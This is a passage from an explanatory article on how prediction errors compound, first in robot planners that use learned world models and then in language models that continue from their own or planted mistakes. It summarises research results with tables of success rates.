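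The resulting model generates 17 frames a second on a single processor, with a delay of less than a second. But it was trained on clips of about five seconds, and quality still declines in videos much longer than that.

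## Robots that plan inside a learned model of the world

The weather and video models above only predict, but a robot can use the same kind of rollout to choose its actions. It predicts the results of many possible plans and carries out the one that looks best. To do this, it needs a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action.

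A model's errors do more harm in planning than in forecasting. A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can rank first because the model is wrong about it. A weather model's errors, by contrast, don't depend on what weather people want.

### One cycle of planning

Many recent world models predict a summary of the camera image instead of the image itself. A network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and the world model predicts how these numbers will change. The goal is usually another image, such as one of a block in its target position, which the encoder converts in the same way. The robot then repeats this cycle:

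1. The planner proposes a set of action sequences, at first at random.
2. The world model rolls each sequence forward from the current state, one step at a time.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted end state and the goal.
4. The planner proposes new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, of the resulting plan.
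6. The camera records what actually happened, and planning starts again from the new image.

Engineers call this model predictive control. The usual search method, the cross-entropy method, draws each round's action sequences from a normal distribution fitted to the best sequences from the previous round. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested two published world models that plan this way. With the developers' settings, the planner runs 30 rounds of 300 sequences and uses the average of the ten best sequences from the last round as its plan.

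Gradient-based planning needs far fewer rollouts. It starts from one random sequence of actions and calculates how a small change to each action would change the predicted distance to the goal. It then adjusts all the actions slightly to shorten that distance, and repeats.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the true values of the possible plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model scores each plan at its true value plus an independent error, also with standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score.

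| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The errors average zero over all the plans, but they make up half of the winning plan's score. In this example, a wider search still finds better plans, but it also increases the overestimate from 1.09 to 2.72.

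Halving every score would remove the overestimate without changing which plan the planner chooses. The gap between that plan and the best one is therefore information loss, because no planner could choose better from these scores.

The result is worse when the model scores some plans more accurately than others. Suppose it scores 50 ordinary plans perfectly and 50 unusual ones with an error whose standard deviation is 3. The planner then almost always picks an unusual plan, whose score averages 7.1 and whose true value averages 0.7. The best ordinary plan is worth 2.2 on average. A planner that accounted for the error in the unusual plans' scores would multiply those scores by a tenth and pick the best ordinary plan, so most of this loss is mismatch loss.

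Zhang and Li looked for such errors by running the planner's candidate sequences in a simulator. In PointMaze, one of the tasks, the robot pushes a ball through a maze. After a small search of 5 rounds of 64 sequences, the last round contained at least one successful sequence in 90% of episodes. The top-scored sequence succeeded in 56%, compared with 34% for a random sequence from the same round. After the full search, the top-scored sequence did no better than a random one (76% and 77%). By then the search had discarded most of the bad sequences, and the score couldn't be used to tell which of the remaining ones would succeed.

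Some of these mistakes come from the score rather than from the world model. Zhang and Li also scored each candidate on the image it actually led to, which removes all prediction error. They measured how far the top-scored candidate fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is a random pick. For one of the models, switching from predicted to actual images cut the shortfall on PointMaze from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of it came from wrong predictions. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the shortfall fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the distance between two latent states is a poor measure of how close the block is to its target.

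### What makes errors grow

Compounding error also affects planners, because they rely on rollouts. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested whether the system, the data or the model affects this error most. They trained one-step models on simulated systems, including a simple linear one whose stability they could set exactly.

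The rollout error depended mostly on the system being modelled. When the linear system was stable, so that differences between two states died out, the error soon levelled off. As the system approached instability, the error rose steeply, which is consistent with the rollout bound. More random noise in the system raised the error without making it grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 had little effect if the system's stability stayed similar. Changing the network's size, depth or amount of training data also had little effect on the linear system.

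That last result is weaker than it looks. In the linear system, the effect of each action changed at random from one trial to the next, and the model couldn't know how. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold, so most of the error came from this missing information, and a better model couldn't have reduced it. Even a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. On simulated robots, the choice of model mattered more, but no type was best everywhere.

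Lambert and colleagues also note that in most cases the error levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control.

Longer time steps helped on a real robot, a 27-gram quadcopter. Models trained on less frequent readings predicted its motion more accurately, even though the same number of steps then covered more time. Longer steps had made weather models' forecasts worse.

### Copying an expert

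Like a planner, a model trained by imitation learning makes choices that determine its later inputs. It learns to copy an expert, for example by predicting how a human driver would steer for each camera image. If it steers slightly wrong, the next image shows the car off-centre, and a good driver's recordings contain few such images.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse a model can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the model's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches. Let T be the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The model's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and up to T steps can go wrong after it.

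For example, suppose a model should output the same value, 0 or 1, at every step. It copies its previous output, but at each step it has a 0.001 probability of switching to the other value. If it were always given the correct previous value, it would produce an average of 0.1 wrong outputs in 100 steps. When it copies its own outputs, it produces an average of 4.7, because after one copying error every output is wrong until another error reverses it. Over 200 steps the average is 17.7, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number of wrong outputs.

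The bound assumes only that the cost per step is limited and that ε holds on the expert's states. It describes the worst case; if the model recovers within a step or two of each mistake, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first model learns from the expert's driving. That model then drives, and the expert gives the correct steering for each image from that drive. The developers add these images and answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, and repeat. This is matched training, and it has to be repeated because each new model reaches different states.

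After enough rounds, the best resulting model has a total cost at most about uTε higher than the expert's, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because the expert can steer back to the centre. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

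DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in any state the model reaches, and a training method that meets certain mathematical conditions. The ε in its bound is the lowest error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve on all the states collected. This error may be higher than the error on the expert's states alone, because the model has to learn to recover from mistakes as well as to drive.

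Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. When a model was trained only on a human's laps, its kart kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

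### Training a world model on its own predictions

The same idea can improve a world model, with recorded data in place of the expert. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) calls this method Data as Demonstrator. Suppose a recording contains the positions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and the model predicts 2.2 after 1.0. The method adds a training example with 2.2 as the input and 3.0, the next recorded position, as the answer. It does this at each step of a rollout, retrains the model on the old and new examples, and repeats. The pushforward trick for weather and fluid models later used similar training examples.

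Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, applied this to linear models of a slot car on a track and a simulated pole balanced on a cart. On one slot-car recording, ordinary training produced a model that multiplied some errors by 1.0122 at every step, making them 38 times larger after 300 steps. Retraining lowered the factor to 0.9986, which shrinks such errors by about a third over the same 300 steps. The prediction error 300 steps ahead fell from 0.541 laps to 0.029. On a second recording, where ordinary training had worked well, it fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079. For the cart and pole, it fell by about a quarter.

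The method needs no new data from the real system, but the answers it trains the model to give can be wrong. For example, an object that really was at 2.2 might move to 3.2, not 3.0. The model learns to return to the recorded path, which makes its predictions less sensitive to differences in the input, much as random noise injection does. This helps when the difference is the model's own error, but it could mislead a planner when the robot really is in an unusual position.

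*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) describes a game in which it helps to train a model on its own flawed predictions. The player shoots at three targets with small bullseyes that move from side to side. The model receives only the current picture, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving. An ordinary model misplaces a few pixels, then has to predict the next picture from one unlike any in its training data. After a few steps it predicts that whole targets disappear, so it can't be used to plan shots. A model trained to predict the real next picture from its own flawed one makes the same first mistake, but the targets stay in place in its later predictions.

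Talvitie introduced this training in 2014 under the name Hallucinated Replay. The 2017 paper proves that if the environment is deterministic and the actions in the rollout do not depend on the state, a model's error on its own predicted states gives a tighter bound on the planning error than its ordinary one-step error does.

The method fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a coin lands once and then stays as it is. Even a perfect model will sometimes predict tails when the real coin shows heads. The training example then has the predicted tails as its input and the real heads as its answer. After many such examples, the model learns that a coin lying on the table can turn over. Multi-step training blurred weather forecasts for a similar reason.

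In *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016) extended Data as Demonstrator to systems that respond to actions and used the resulting models to control physical robots. More recent results suggest that training on a few predicted steps is enough. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) trained world models on their own predictions for different numbers of steps and measured how far ahead a target could be before the model stopped reliably ranking an expert's actions above random ones. For the model with the most consistent results, five-step training extended this range from five steps to ten, and training on up to twenty steps didn't extend it further.

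### Short rollouts and several models

Another way to limit compounding error is to keep rollouts short and start them from states the real system has visited, so the predictions never get far from real data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) trains the robot's control rule on many such rollouts.

Their method also trains several networks and picks one at random for each step of a rollout, which makes it harder for the control rule to exploit the mistakes of any single network. Other planners average the networks' predictions. In the example with 100 plans, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the true value of the chosen plan from 1.77 to 2.29 and cut the overestimate from 1.77 to 0.46.

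Disagreement among several models can also show where their predictions are doubtful. The models tend to agree in familiar states, where they have all learned from similar examples, and often disagree in unfamiliar ones, so a planner can give lower scores to plans on which they differ. This would solve the problem of the 50 unusual plans if their disagreement matched the real error. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake, which neither averaging their predictions nor comparing them reveals.

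Short rollouts also have a drawback, which Alrasheed and colleagues measured on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. An expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, but the planner looked only five steps ahead. When it planned with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exact, it succeeded in 92% of episodes with a target five steps away and 41% with a target twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, so prediction errors explain almost none of the failures at that distance.

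Useful actions don't always bring the robot closer to the goal immediately. An arm may have to move around an object before grasping it. If the planner predicts only the first part of this detour, its predictions won't include the progress that makes the detour worthwhile.

Longer rollouts helped despite their larger errors. When the planner aimed for the final goal, looking thirty steps ahead instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computing. Keeping the five-step rollout but giving the planner nearby subgoals raised success from 30% to 76%. These subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot with a new task wouldn't have.

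### When the planner follows the model's slopes

Gradient-based planning exploits model errors more directly than search does. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this on PointMaze by comparing the distance to the goal that the model predicted for a plan with the distance when they ran the plan in the simulator. As gradient-based planning continued, the predicted distance fell but the simulated distance didn't. With the cross-entropy method, which is a form of search, the two stayed nearly equal.

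They tried two kinds of fine-tuning to close this gap. One, online world modelling, is DAgger with the simulator as the expert. The planner makes a plan, the simulator runs it, and the model trains on the result. Unlike Data as Demonstrator, it provides the true next state for the robot's actual state.

Adversarial world modelling trains the model without a simulator. For each recorded step, it calculates which small changes to the latent state and action would most increase the model's prediction error. It makes those changes, within a fixed limit, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway.

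The table gives the results over 50 episodes per task. The first four rows show the percentage of successes. The last two show how closely the final shape matched the target, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | Search, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Move a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
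| Pass through a door in a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reach a point with a two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Arrange a rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Arrange loose particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Adversarial training made gradient-based planning about as good as search, in a tenth of the time. It scored 6 points higher than search on the maze and 10 points higher on the arm, but with 50 episodes these differences could be due to chance. Online training helped only in the maze.

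The seventh test used real recordings of people wearing cameras and motion sensors. The planner had to find movements that would bring a body into a target pose, and each action consisted of 48 numbers. Adversarial training reduced the error on longer plans, and on the longest ones search did worse than either gradient version. No robot carried out the plans.

### Why more data failed and worst-case changes worked

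Retraining on the planner's own trajectories fails even though it is matched training in the strict sense. It corrects the model's predictions at the points the planner visited, but gradient-based planning depends on the model's gradients, which can be badly wrong even where the predictions are accurate.

For example, suppose the true distance to the goal falls by 1 for each unit of an action a, and the model adds a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000a). The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −11 and 9, so a planner that follows the slope can get stuck in the nearest dip. The ripple barely affects a search that compares widely spaced values of a.

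Small errors can also add up. Suppose a plan contains 100 numbers, and each can make the predicted distance too low or too high by 0.01. In a random plan most of these errors cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.1. A planner that follows the slopes can adjust all 100 numbers so that every error favours the plan, for a total error of 1. If retraining removes some of these errors, the planner can exploit others.

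Like noise injection, adversarial training approximately penalises a model for responding steeply to changes in its inputs, but it concentrates on the direction in which the errors add up. In the example with 100 numbers, a worst-case change has ten times the effect of a random change of the same size.

Measurements by Agrawal and colleagues fit this explanation. They plotted the predicted distance for a range of plans near the expert's. Adversarial training made the plotted surface smoother and reduced the gap between predicted and simulated results. Online training had almost no effect on either, so they concluded that more data alone would not make gradient-based planning work.

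That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Online training used 500 trajectories in the maze and 6,000 for the T-shaped block, while adversarial training used 2,000 and 20,000. The two methods used the same number only for the wall task. On that task, as the size of the adversarial changes increased from zero, success didn't consistently rise or fall until the changes to the latent state became large. With no changes, the adversarial method is just further training on the recorded data, so some of its gain on the wall task may come from the extra training.

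### Real robots and better proposals

Evidence from real robots is still limited. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated their ranking test on 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, but no model controlled the arm. Their models ranked the recorded actions reliably for targets at most five steps ahead, and some failed even at one step. A published model trained on other robot data ranked the recorded actions better than chance at one step ahead but close to chance at ten.

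*World Action Planner* (2026) uses a world model that predicts what two cameras beside a real robot will see. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, uses these predictions to revise the planned actions, for example to avoid a collision. In the published examples, the predicted images match the real ones even for lifting movements that were absent from the training data. But these examples were selected from successful placements, so they don't show how often the predictions fail.

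Both approaches restrict the planner to sensible candidates, which leaves it fewer errors to exploit. In simulation, Alrasheed and colleagues used a trained robot policy to propose eight action sequences at each step and the world model to choose among them, with subgoals supplied by an expert. The success rate over the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, success was highest with sixteen proposals. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the policy's proposals were good.

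### How much replanning corrects

Replanning limits compounding error because every new plan starts from an observation instead of a prediction. Zhang and Li compared planning once with planning again after each of the six actions in an episode. The table shows the success rates for one of their two models.

| Task | Search | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 61.8 | 89.6 |
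| PointMaze | full | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T | small | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T | full | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall | small | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall | full | 73.6 | 87.5 |

Replanning prevented almost three-quarters of the failures on PointMaze with a small search, but almost none on Push-T with a full search. Part of the gain comes from searching six times instead of once. In a separate test on Push-T with the same total amount of search, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52.

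Replanning can't correct a mistake that recurs in every plan, or undo an action that has already knocked an object off the table. In the robot-arm tasks, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30% when the planner planned five steps ahead, because the goal was out of reach each time. With thirty-step rollouts, it raised success from 36% to 52%. The gradient-based planner also replanned after every action, but with the original model it still failed in 20% to 58% of episodes on the four tasks scored by success.

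Planning also takes time. A simulator can pause while the planner computes, but real objects keep moving. For the T-shaped block, Agrawal and colleagues' search method took from a few minutes to more than half an hour per plan, while their gradient method took from seconds to a couple of minutes. They leave open whether even the faster method could replan often enough on a real robot.

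## Language models that continue from their own mistakes

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A robot that replans gets a new camera image after every action, which can show where its last plan went wrong, but a language model gets no such correction as it writes.

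In basic training, the model learns to predict each token of a human text from the human tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to maximise:

log P(y) = Σ log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

In training, a language model predicts each token from earlier tokens written by a person, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own output. The mismatch would not affect a perfect model, since its text would have the same distribution as human text. But a real model sometimes writes something no person would have written, and then has to continue from text unlike its training data.

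After a wrong step in a solution, a language model still has the full question in its input, whereas a demand model given a wrong weather forecast lacks the true temperature. The best possible language model could ignore the wrong step and start again, so there is no information loss, and any drop in accuracy is mismatch loss. This no longer holds once a mistake has effects outside the text, for example when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes a file it will need later.

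### Mixing the model's own words into training

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed giving the model some of its own words during training. For each prediction, the model receives the true previous word with probability ε and otherwise a word it generated itself. An untrained model's output is almost random, so ε starts near 1 and falls during training. One of their schedules is ε = k/(k + exp(i/k)), where i is the number of training steps so far and k sets how slowly ε falls.

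They tested the method on a network that captions photographs. Both scores in the table measure overlap with human-written captions, and higher is better.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Increasingly the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Increasingly a random word | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random words, a form of noise injection, gave about a fifth of the scheduled version's gain on one score and half on the other. The network that always continued from its own words learned very little. Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning contest with the scheduled version.

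Later that year, Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the method trains the model towards the wrong distribution. Suppose that half of all captions read "stop sign" and the other half "polar bear". When the first word is replaced by the model's own choice, the second word stays as it was, so the model may see "polar" and be told that the right continuation is "sign". If ε is one half, the model minimises its training loss by learning:

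P(bear | polar) = ε·1 + (1 − ε)·½ = 0.75

With unlimited data, the model would still write "polar sign" in a quarter of the captions that start with "polar". At ε = 0, it would ignore the first word completely. Huszár argues that for longer texts, the ideal model would only count the words so far and write whatever is common at that position.

DAgger avoids this problem because its expert responds to the state the model has reached. In scheduled sampling, the target word comes from the original sentence, so it doesn't take into account the word the model produced. Talvitie's training method failed on the coin toss for the same reason.

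Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling worked in the contest partly because training stopped before the model reached the wrong distribution. It may also have helped that a photograph determines much of its caption, so the original next word often still fits after the previous word is changed. Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy (F1) from 86.5 to 88.1 in converting sentences into grammatical trees, a task where the input almost completely determines the output. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's objection but takes the improvements as a sign that ordinary training needs fixing.

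Another drawback of the original method is slower training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that it has to generate words one after another, whereas ordinary training of a modern language model processes all positions in a text at once.

Huszár also doubted that exposure bias was the main cause of bad text. Ordinary training heavily penalises a model for giving a real sentence a tiny probability, but only lightly for giving some probability to nonsense. A model that can't fit the language exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely, and it will write some nonsense even when it has made no earlier mistake.

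### How errors limit the length of a task

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes H steps without error with probability p^H. The length at which its success rate falls to s is therefore:

H = ln s / ln p

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, half of all runs have failed by step 69, and if p = 0.999, half have failed by step 693. For 80% of runs to succeed, they can be only about a third as long, at 22 and 223 steps respectively.

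In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. They cite METR, an independent evaluator, which found in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling requires halving the error rate per step. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

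If such a task takes 1,000 actions, the formula implies that an agent needs 99.93% accuracy per action to succeed half the time. Agents can succeed with lower accuracy because they do correct mistakes, for example when a program they wrote fails a test. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors can complete tasks about as long as one that errs on 0.1%.

The assumption that every step is equally likely to be correct, regardless of earlier mistakes, also fails. Some steps are harder than others, and accuracy can change as the text grows or as mistakes accumulate in it.

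### A conversation with planted errors

To study this change, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

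All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give the same result, so accuracy must have been considerably lower on later turns than on the first.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a long conversation, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored that turn by itself, so a model could get it right even if an earlier total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn because the conversation was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

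Greater size helped models stay accurate over long histories, but it did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a pattern of mistakes in its history, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

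Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to err once its history contains mistakes, so it can't cause the first mistake or affect how far the model gets without error. It matters in tasks where a mistake can be repaired, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the model needs to recover.

Agents behave similarly in more realistic tests. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and judged that about 20% resembled self-conditioning in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in an online shopping test and 48% in a test of household tasks described in text. These figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

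Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models that were only prompted to reason step by step still showed self-conditioning. The Qwen3 reasoning models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its input. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new one.

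Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers when it answered directly, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, could add more than 100. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 test, added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula requires about 99.99% accuracy per step.

### Failed attempts at the same problem

Reasoning models do much worse when the context contains a failed attempt at the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They gave each model a prompt containing a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and told it to check each solution, give a verdict on it, and then solve the problem.

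The drafts were realistic because they came from the three open-weight models that did best on each set, and Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics contest, and on 132 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, one wrong draft | GPQA, two wrong drafts |
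|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |

Cheng and colleagues put the typical drop at 10–20%, but it varied widely between models. The strongest proprietary models, which they tested only on contest mathematics, lost little or no accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B lost well over half of its accuracy on both sets. Given a wrong draft, it did worse on GPQA than random guessing among four options, so the draft was leading it to wrong answers.

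The new answers also resembled the drafts in structure. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They drew each answer as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it were.

Keeping part of a failed draft can make a problem impossible to solve. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once. A draft might begin with 3 × 8 = 24, which already reaches the target, but no way of using the remaining 3 and 8 keeps the result at 24. A model that keeps this first step can't find the solution, which is 8/(3 − 8/3).

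Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the tests. Models did not always benefit from discovering the error themselves, either. GPT-OSS-20B scored 25.0% on the GPQA questions where it had correctly rejected the draft, compared with 44.8% on the same questions without a draft. Nemotron-7B, in contrast, improved from 50.8% to 56.5% after rejecting the draft. The ability to recognise an error therefore seems to be separate from the ability to avoid its influence.

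This is a problem for systems that repeatedly ask a model to improve its own answer. When GPT-OSS-20B did this, its accuracy gradually fell, while taking a majority vote over independent answers improved it. Its results on ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, suggest why. It was right 51.9% of the time with no draft, 73.1% with a correct draft and 17.5% with a wrong one. Drafts therefore help on average only if more than about 62% of them are right, and only about 52% of the model's own answers are.

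### Why reasoning helped in one test and not the other

Both papers tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. But the mistakes were of different kinds. In the running-sum test, they were answers to earlier turns, and a reasoning model could work on the new turn without consulting them. In *Contextual Drag*, the mistake was a full attempt at the same problem, and the model was told in the prompt to study the attempt and allowed to reuse its sound parts.

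The running sum is also easy to check, since checking it takes only a dictionary and addition. But when a flawed contest solution has misled one of the best open-weight models, finding the flaw may be as hard as solving the problem.

The instruction to check the draft is only part of the explanation. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's HMMT score rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, still below the 58.6% the model scored without a draft. On GPQA, removing the instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 34.2% to 22.7%.

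A wrong answer can mislead a model even without an argument to support it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted bare answers into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. On 43 problems about shapes, inserting two wrong replies lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 84.6% to 79.3%. The three models lost an average of 37% of their original accuracy, or about 20 percentage points.

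Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, lost at most 7.5 points on Cheng and colleagues' contest problems but more in Nam and colleagues' tests. Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens and did not ask it to check the earlier answers. Either of these choices, or the difference in problems, could explain the larger loss.

Repeating a wrong reply lowered accuracy further. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-3B fell from 58.0% to 48.1% after one wrong reply and to 37.8% after five. Nam and colleagues chose the wrong answers at random, so the answers did not have to be plausible to lower accuracy. After ten repetitions, at least three-quarters of the mistakes that seven small models made on GPQA were copies of the wrong answer they had been given.

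Models also copy text that contains no error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 49 different replies on average when asked the same open-ended question 50 times. It gave only eight different replies when the conversation already contained one of its replies five times. This supports Sinha and colleagues' view that the models continue a pattern whether it is right or wrong.

### Errors planted in the reasoning itself

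A model can also make a mistake partway through its own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had another model insert an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15. The first model then continued as if it had written the error itself. In a second version, all models continued from openings that a different model had written. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

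| Model | No planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1 recovered from most of the errors, and on harder contest problems it lost only two points. LLaMA and Qwen 2.5 were not trained as reasoning models, but they still recovered in over 40% of cases, if every correct final answer on their own text counts as a recovery. In one example, LLaMA used an overtime rate of 1.5, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem and recalculated.

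QwQ is also a reasoning model, but it recovered well from errors only in text it had written itself. Silver and colleagues found that it started to check itself only if the opening was written in a suitable style, so a mismatch in style could prevent it from correcting errors.

Many of these errors are easier to find than those in *Contextual Drag*, because they contradict the problem or a simple calculation. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may make recovery artificially easy. R1's results show that a model can learn to correct slips in its own reasoning, but they give little evidence on whether it can correct a mistaken approach that looks sound at every step.

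### Cleaning the context

The simplest remedy is to delete the failed attempt and start again. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, this restores the original accuracy by definition, because it is the same as having no draft. Deleting the attempt also discards any useful work in it.

Sinha and colleagues tried a partial version, in which Gemma3-12B saw only the most recent turns of the running sum. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it ran without error. This works because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new number. In a task that depends on something said much earlier, deleting old turns would remove mismatch loss but cause information loss.

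Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before using it. In the first, the model revises the draft. In the second, it writes a plan without seeing the draft, then keeps only the draft steps that are correct and fit the plan. The table shows GPQA scores. The final prompt in these runs included no request for a check, so the scores for the wrong draft differ from those given earlier.

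| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft revised | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

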